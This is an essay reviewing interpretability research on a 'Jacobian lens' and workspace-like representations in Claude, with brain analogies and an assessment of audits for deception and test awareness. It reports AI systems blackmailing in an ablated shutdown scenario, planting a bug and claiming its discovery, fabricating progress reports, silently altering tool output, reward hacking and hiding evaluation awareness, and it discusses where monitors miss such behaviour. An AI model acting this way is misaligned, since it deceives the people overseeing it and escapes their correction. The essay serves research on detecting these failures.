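Another experiment tested for competition, which the theory also predicts. Claude had to copy a sentence while thinking about two other things. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared together at about the rate expected by chance. But when one of the tasks was a sum, the concept and the answer rarely appeared at the same token (9% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance). The answer also appeared in only 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only extra task. Dehaene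 and Naccache regard this as evidence of limited capacity, though they say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those in people.

### A theory that is itself in dispute

A close match with global workspace theory would mean less if the theory were wrong about the brain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* by the Cogitate Consortium, is the largest direct test so far. It compared the theory with a rival, integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system act on one another as a whole. The rival theory predicts that the most important activity occurs towards the back of the brain.

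Supporters of both theories helped design the experiments and agreed on their predictions in advance. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), including Dehaene, published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The study had 256 participants. According to *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, separate groups had brain scans, recordings from outside the head, or recordings from electrodes inside the skull. Participants looked at images shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

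Global workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, because the contents of the workspace change both times. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later analysis of such tests, notes that prefrontal sites responded strongly when images appeared but didn't show the predicted burst when they vanished. Other parts of the brain did respond at that moment, so insensitive instruments are unlikely to explain the missing burst. The sustained synchrony that the rival theory predicted at the back of the brain was also missing.

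The consortium didn't declare either theory refuted, and supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to compare the theories in monkeys and mice.

Researchers can replace one concept with another in the J-space and see whether Claude's answer changes, however the dispute about the prefrontal cortex ends. Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results but takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace. The dispute does weaken predictions that rest on the analogy alone, such as that entry into the J-space is sudden and exclusive, because it is still unsettled whether the brain works that way.

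### A narrow layer in a model of the eye

Another comparison is with the optic nerve, a physical bottleneck between the eye and the brain. The human eye has around a hundred million light-sensitive cells, but the nerve has only about a million fibres to carry their signals. The cells that feed the nerve mostly respond to a spot of light with a dark surround, or the reverse. In the first visual area of the cortex, many cells respond instead to edges at a particular angle.

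Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex through Anatomically Constrained Deep CNNs*, tested whether the narrow nerve could explain this difference. They trained image classifiers whose first layers represented the retina and whose later layers represented the cortex, and varied the number of channels at the retina's output. When the output layer was narrow, it learned spot-and-surround filters, and edge filters appeared in the next part of the network. Without the narrowing, edge filters appeared in the retinal layers.

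This is the kind of controlled comparison that the work on speech recognisers and autoencoders lacked. The networks had the same task and similar designs, and narrowing one layer changed what it represented. But the researchers were studying vision and didn't test whether the narrow version was easier to read. That might depend on what a reader wanted to know, because spots are easy to describe but edges give more information about the shapes of objects.

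The layers after the bottleneck also affected what it encoded. When the model's cortex was simple, the retina became a set of nonlinear feature detectors that discarded much of the image. When the cortex was more complex, the retina passed on a more faithful and nearly linear encoding of the scene. Even at the same bottleneck width, a linear decoder would recover more of the image from the second kind of retina, but the encoding would reveal less about what the network would do with it.

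The retina's output in these networks is a cut, which the J-space is not, so the two are only loosely comparable.

### A hub for meaning

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) takes its analogy from a different theory of the brain, the hub-and-spoke model. In this model, separate regions handle the look, sound and name of a thing, and a hub in the anterior temporal lobes, near the temples, connects them. Some of the evidence for the model comes from patients with damage to the hub, who gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, whether they see a picture or hear a word.

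Wu and colleagues propose that language models use a similar hub to connect languages and types of input. They found that in the middle layers, sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced more similar activations than unrelated sentences did. When they applied the logit lens, the middle layers often decoded to words in the model's main training language, usually English, even when the input was in another language. They found related patterns for arithmetic, code, images and sound.

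The English words are harder to interpret than they look, because a word can score higher just by having a longer vector. Nanda raised this concern about similar results from the Jacobian lens, and it applies to the logit lens too. Suppose an activation of length 1 has a cosine of 0.5 with the model's vectors for both the English and the Chinese word for "dog". If the English vector has length 1.2 and the Chinese one has length 1, the English word scores 0.6 and the Chinese one 0.5, even though the activation doesn't favour either.

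Interventions give better evidence of a shared space. Wu and colleagues changed activations using directions taken from one type of input and found predictable effects on another. For example, directions derived from English words could make Spanish or Chinese text more positive or negative. This would be hard to explain if each language had a separate representation of sentiment. Nanda's team also read and swapped intermediate concepts across languages in Qwen. Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors resemble text activations from middle layers, which also fits the idea of a shared space.

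A shared space would make monitoring easier, because a probe trained on English might also work on Chinese text or pictures. But the model also has to keep track of which language it is using to reply in the right one. That information isn't part of the shared meaning, so someone who read only the shared space would miss it.

### What the analogies are good for

Analogies with the brain have been most useful as a source of experiments. One was based on psychologists' tests of whether people can deliberately avoid a suggested answer. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude 63 descriptions that hinted at something without naming it. For a trip with croissants and the Louvre, for example, they sometimes asked Claude to name the country and sometimes to name a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but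 made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing it from the late workspace layers made Claude less likely to say "France" in both cases.

The same word in the J-space seems to have different uses at different layers. In the early layers, "France" helps Claude avoid saying the word, while in the late layers it is closer to an intention to say it. Someone who finds "France" with the lens therefore has to know the layer to interpret it.

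Dehaene and Naccache suggested a second experiment. People can learn without awareness that one event accompanies another if the two overlap, but they seem to need awareness if there is a gap of a second or two. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last, with a varying number of words between them. For example, "violin" at the start always meant "river" at the end. Dehaene and Naccache report preliminary results in which removing the J-space harmed Claude's predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. This is surprising because a transformer's attention can access the first word directly, and researchers might not have thought to test it without the analogy to the brain.

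The analogies with the brain don't show that everything relevant passes through the bottleneck. Global workspace theory implies the opposite, since it holds that most of the brain's processing takes place outside the workspace. People with blindsight, which is caused by damage to the visual parts of the brain, can guess the position of objects better than chance while denying that they see them. A perfect record of such a person's workspace would omit the information behind those guesses.

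Claude behaves similarly. When the Anthropic researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

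## What audits of these representations find and miss

An auditor can find what they are looking for without reading everything a model computes, as long as the part they read contains it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several audits that used the Jacobian lens to look for deception in language models and for signs that the models had detected that they were being tested. These audits are good evidence that the lens can find both, but much weaker evidence about how often it misses them or raises a false alarm.

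### Reading Claude during safety tests

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. As Claude read them, before it wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", then "survival" and "shutdown". It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early on, which suggests that Claude recognised the story as invented.

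To test whether this recognition affected Claude's behavior, the Anthropic researchers collected 28 words and word fragments that had ranked among the lens's top 20, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". They ablated their directions at every token throughout the workspace layers and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| | No ablation | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude said that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
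| Claude attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Claude still refused in most of the ablated runs, often reasoning that blackmail would be wrong whatever its own situation. So its good behaviour didn't depend only on spotting the test, though that seems to have contributed.

Nanda considers the result confounded. Removing the direction for "fake" also makes Claude less likely to write "fake", and leaving the test out of its reasoning may by itself change what Claude does. He still expects a real effect in the same direction, because Claude never attempted blackmail in the unablated runs, including the roughly 52 (29% of 180) where it didn't mention a test. If failing to mention the test were enough to produce blackmail 7% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 52 runs would be about 2%. That figure is rough, since all the runs come from six prompts and the runs where Claude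 didn't mention a test may differ in other ways. Ablating 28 unrelated words as a control would show how much blackmail comes from simply disturbing the model.

The lens can also suggest explanations when nobody knows why a model did something. When Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research, a testing program returned fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and reported progress that it had made up. Inside the fabricated results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so Claude had apparently taken them for a prompt injection. Nanda writes that he wouldn't have thought of this explanation himself, and he considers the case strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

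He is less convinced by a set of transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in code and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, then "fake" as it began to add the bug. In another, a tool returned a wrong value and the model silently replaced it with the right one. The lens showed "secret" after the wrong value appeared, but it had shown "hiding" before the tool returned anything. The Anthropic researchers attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. A monitor that searched for this word would have raised an alarm before the model did anything wrong.

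### Models with planted flaws

Nobody knows for certain what an audit of an ordinary model should find, so researchers also test their methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw.

To make a model that cheats on programming tasks, MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained it on invented documents describing ways to cheat. They then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat often and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training then removed only some of the misalignment. The Anthropic researchers compared the model after each of these three stages with a baseline that had gone through none. They gave all four versions 40 ordinary coding prompts, such as a request for a function that checks credit card numbers, and counted how often words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked in the lens's top ten.

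When they forced the answer to begin with "I" and read the lens at that word, it showed many such words for all three misaligned versions and almost none for the baseline. The signal was weaker over the first 20 tokens the models generated freely, which a monitor would normally have to read. On prompts unrelated to code, no version showed a signal.

The words were already common after the first stage, before any reinforcement learning. The documents may have given the model a disposition to deceive, or they may have made it associate coding with the topic of deception, which they described. Nanda raises a similar doubt about model organisms in general, which may represent the narrow subject of their training regardless of the prompt. He also suspects that this kind of misalignment is easy to detect, and isn't particularly impressed.

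Marks and colleagues described the second model organism in 2025. They trained it to believe that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and to exploit those biases without telling the user. The Anthropic researchers gave it neutral questions ("What is 17 times 23?"), requests that touched on one of the biases, and questions about itself. In all three categories, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of its answers. Neither word appeared for a baseline model without the hidden objective, or when the researchers applied the logit lens to the flawed model at the same positions.

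The logit lens sometimes does nearly as well as the Jacobian lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both to look for answers that Minerva-7B had suppressed. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the network, the Jacobian lens found them on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21.

In the original study by Marks and colleagues, several teams had to discover the hidden objective themselves, whereas the researchers who tested the lens already knew to count "reward" and "bias". Someone without that knowledge might have overlooked these two words, because the list also included others such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt".

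### Why a list of words has no false-alarm rate

The Jacobian lens has no false-alarm rate because it doesn't flag anything. It ranks the whole vocabulary at every layer and every token, so some word always comes first. To turn the ranking into a detector, someone has to decide which words count, how high they must rank, and at how many layers and tokens. The false-alarm rate is then the share of innocent transcripts that meet this rule.

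These decisions matter because coincidences are likely in a long transcript. Suppose a suspicious word reaches the top 25 for innocent reasons at one token in 10,000. If these appearances are independent, a 5,000-token transcript has a 39% chance of containing at least one. With 28 such words, we would expect an average of 14 appearances per transcript.

The tests on model organisms included models without a planted flaw, and the suspicious words rarely appeared in them. But even if a detector raised no false alarms on 40 prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%, which would be far too high for detecting a flaw that is rare in real use.

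In an appendix on measuring awareness of being tested, the Anthropic researchers used the lens as something like a detector. Their score was the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". They compared this score with flags from a grader that read the output of a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in sentences. The grader had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The lens score was higher at a flagged position than at an unflagged one 85% of the time (an AUROC of 0.853).

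The score also fell, as expected, on all eleven sets of tests when the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more like real use, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. But scores for tests and ordinary use overlapped a lot. Of sixteen evaluations, four scored no higher on average than real coding sessions, and six no higher than real conversations. Some of this overlap may be correct, since a model may fail to recognise a test, and some could be noise, because "fictional" might also score highly when people discuss novels. Without a label for each transcript, there is no way to tell how much of the overlap comes from each cause.

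*Telling FIBS* (2026), which used a different set of tools, shows how much the base rate matters. It tested three ways of catching eight model organisms when they lied about their hidden goals: an activation oracle (a copy of a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), a probe, and the organism's self-report. Their median AUROCs were 0.94, 0.91 and 0.91, but with the threshold set to flag at most 2% of honest answers, they caught only 43%, 40% and 39% of the lies. The self-report did almost as well as the two methods that read activations.

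Suppose an auditor runs the activation oracle on 100,000 answers, of which 200 are lies. That is one in 500, close to the share of positions that the grader flagged in the Opus 4.6 transcripts. If the oracle works as well as it did in the benchmark, and wrongly flags a full 2% of honest answers, the results would be these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 86 | 114 |
| Honest answers | 1,996 | 97,804 |

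Only about 4% of the flagged answers are lies, and the oracle misses more than half of the lies. If lies and honest answers were equally common, about 96% of the flagged answers would be lies, even though the oracle would be no better at telling them apart.

For half of the flagged answers to be lies, the oracle's false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.09% while it still caught as many lies. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,500 honest answers with no false alarms. An auditor who reads every flagged transcript carefully could accept that only 4% of the flagged answers are lies, because reading 2,082 answers is much less work than reading 100,000. But a flag alone would be poor grounds for accusing a model of lying.

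### A test with a label for every prompt

Better labels are especially important for awareness of testing, because what models write about it is becoming less informative. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while the rate of unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to label its own answers with the sign § whenever it believes someone is evaluating it. They generated 164,470 documents about a fictional family of AI models that do this and trained Qwen on them. They then trained it to keep the sign in its answers but leave the sign and any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning. Finally, they tested whether various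 tools could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They built every tool on the original Qwen, so none could have learned what the sign means.

No tool consistently predicted it better than chance. The tools included ten linear probes, activation oracles, and 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens on groups of words related to evaluation or deployment.

The lens's much better AUROC of 0.853 on Opus 4.6 came from a test that measured something different. The model that Donnelly and colleagues trained mostly used the sign on questions that looked like exam questions. When a system prompt identified it as one of the fictional models, it used the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The words "fictional" and "simulation" fit a staged story about blackmail better than a multiple-choice question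 about chemistry, so a score based on those two words could work on staged stories and still fail on exam questions.

The sign is also an imperfect label. In agentic scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, it appeared in only 0.4% of runs even when the system prompt explicitly identified the interaction as an evaluation, so its absence on such tasks doesn't show that the model was unaware of being evaluated. The result on exam questions is harder to dismiss. Donnelly and colleagues point out that their setting should have been easy, since the model relied on conspicuous cues.

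### Cases the lens misses

A model can represent and use a property without the property's name appearing in the lens. The Anthropic researchers showed this with a past-tense probe, after removing the part of the probe's direction that lies in the J-space. A past-tense sentence raised the probe's score by six standard deviations, but the word "past" ranked far down in the lens. In a related experiment, Claude continued a passage in the right tense without "past" ever appearing in the lens. The word appeared when they asked Claude when the events took place.

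Cheating could become as routine for a language model as predicting a verb's tense. The Anthropic researchers warn that a model might practise a kind of misbehaviour until it no longer needs the J-space. They can't tell from their experiments how likely this is, because they haven't found a rule that predicts which tasks use the J-space, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

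The lens can also miss concepts that no single token expresses. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda and his students found that these tokens appeared in the lens when Qwen read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences. Nanda suspects that English-language models represent something similar, but the lens would miss it because no single English word expresses it. For the same reason, the lens might miss a plan that takes a whole sentence to describe.

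Failing to find something in a representation is more informative if the same method has found it elsewhere. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counted how often the lens showed words related to falsehood. For the original model, the lens showed many more of these words when the model repeated a false statement than in a comparison without one. For a model conditioned to accept a statement in its prompt, it showed no more for a false statement than for a true one. The first result shows that the lens can detect disbelief in at least some cases, which makes the second more convincing. The second result still doesn't prove that the conditioned model believes the statement, because the model could represent its doubts in some other way.

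### Tools that read the whole activation

The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations, so most of what a layer represents lies outside it. Two other tools are designed to describe the whole activation.

A sparse autoencoder does this by widening the representation. It learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, often many more than the layer has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation h as

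h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths fᵢ at zero for any given input, so only a few of the hidden layer's units are active at once, even though the layer isn't narrow. The aim is to undo superposition by giving each feature its own unit. The autoencoder that the Anthropic researchers used for one layer of Claude had a million units. Even in the layers with the most overlap, only about 15% of units were closely aligned with the J-space.

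Many of the remaining features represent things an auditor wouldn't care about, such as the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. Nanda expects sparse autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts than the lens does, but also many more unimportant ones. The autoencoders' features also don't come with names, so someone has to work out what each one represents, usually from the texts that activate it most.

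Labeling a feature by the passages it responds to can mislead. One feature responded to passages about neutron capture, a conference in Tallinn and the expansion of the universe, which could reasonably be labeled "technical writing". When the researchers applied the Jacobian lens to the feature's direction, the top words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature also responded to the blackmail scenario. Suppressing the feature reduced the number of runs in which Claude called the scenario a test from 28 to 10 out of 50, which supports a label based on the lens's top words.

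A natural-language autoencoder passes the activation through text instead. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes it, it consists of two adapted copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation:

```
activation → verbaliser → written description → reconstructor → activation
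```

The description is a bottleneck that people can read, and it can express relationships that a list of words can't. For example, a description could read "the model thinks the user is lying", while the lens might show only "user" and "lie". But a description can include claims with no basis in the activation. Good reconstruction doesn't rule this out, since the second copy might rebuild the activation from the accurate parts. The choice of wording could also carry information that a human reader wouldn't notice, much like the leakage in concept bottleneck models.

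The Anthropic researchers compared all three tools by giving them to an automated auditor. The auditor, itself a copy of Opus 4.6, received six transcripts and judged 18 claims about what the model had been representing. It could request a reading at any token. A language model then scored each judgement out of ten, half for the answer and half for the evidence.

The auditor did modestly better with the Jacobian lens than with a sparse autoencoder on four claims and worse on one. It did about as well with the lens as with a natural-language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts. It did much worse with the lens on the other two, scoring 4.5 against 10.0 on a case of reward hacking and 6.0 against 9.9 on a case where the model switched languages.

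In the second of these, someone wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at three in the morning, and the model answered in Russian. According to the natural-language autoencoder, the model represented the user as a Russian speaker from the start, before the word "vodka". The lens showed nothing related to Russian at those early tokens, and the auditor concluded that there were no Russian-specific representations there. The lens's failure to find any was not enough to support that conclusion.

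The benchmark favours the natural-language autoencoder, because the correct answers came from an earlier study that used one. If the early signs of Russian found in that study had been false, the auditor with the lens would have lost points for correctly leaving them out. The lens was also limited to a single layer, although the auditor was instructed to trust ideas more when they appear at several layers. The score doesn't measure how many false discoveries each tool would produce in an open-ended search.

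The methods differ more clearly in how much compute they need. Reading the lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer, and the matrices need computing only once for each model. Nanda and his students built a working lens for Qwen from 25 short texts. For an auditor who wants quick suggestions about thousands of transcripts, these low requirements may matter more than a few points on a benchmark.

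### How much depends on the model organism

A fair comparison of tools needs the same investigator and prompts for each tool. *AuditBench* (2026) comes close by giving an auditing agent readings from 50 fixed prompts, through either an activation oracle or the logit lens, although the two tools read different layers. Even a perfectly fair comparison applies only to the models it includes.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the choice of model matters. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that nearly all the models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Then they tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian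 lens.

How easily a tool could detect a quirk depended strongly on how the model had acquired it. Training a finished model on extra examples, the usual method, often left clearer traces than the more realistic method of mixing the quirk into the model's original training. Quirks were generally much harder to detect when a model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

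Two models can behave alike while one is much easier to read than the other. A tool that finds a planted flaw may miss the same flaw when it arises naturally, which is the case auditors care about most. The models studied had only about a billion parameters, presumably far fewer than Claude has, so the effect may be larger or smaller in Claude.

The study also can't show which tool is best, because it tested them on different tasks. For oracles and steering, an investigator who didn't know the quirk had to guess it from the output. For the two lenses, Szablewski and colleagues already knew the quirk and directly measured the probability of words related to it. The second task is easier, and Anthropic also used it to test the Jacobian lens on model organisms.

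### Changing what the J-space holds

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say should also change how it reasons. The Anthropic researchers tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin ten thousand tasks and interrupted each one at a random turn. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and a reflection that answered it. Haiku had written these reflections using principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, but the researchers left the principles out of the training examples.

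The training rewarded Haiku only for producing the reflection, never for acting differently in the task. Nobody asked the model to reflect in the later tests. One benchmark had 27 transcripts in which an agent had planted a bug and then had to report on its progress. The other had 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn larger fees. A grader scored each answer from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

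Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the lens after training. The researchers ablated the directions for these words, 176 of them on the first benchmark and 63 on the second, in both the original and the trained model:

| Benchmark | Model | No ablation | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Planted bugs | Trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
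| Role-plays | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Role-plays | Trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the planted bugs, the ablation removed most of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, so the new J-space contents seem to have made the trained model more honest. The role-play results are less clear, because the ablation made both models more deceptive and only narrowed the gap between them from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement there must depend on other words or on changes the lens doesn't capture.

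Nanda's objection to the blackmail experiment also applies here, since a model that can't easily write "honestly" may be less able to confess. He likes the method but thinks several theories of how language models work could have suggested it, so its success isn't much evidence for a workspace in particular.

The experiment also shows that developers can change the lens's readings. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor's readings less trustworthy, because the model may learn to change what the monitor detects without changing its behaviour. Reflection training didn't use the lens's readings as a target, and the model's behaviour improved along with them, so these results don't show how reliable the lens would be if a model were trained against it.
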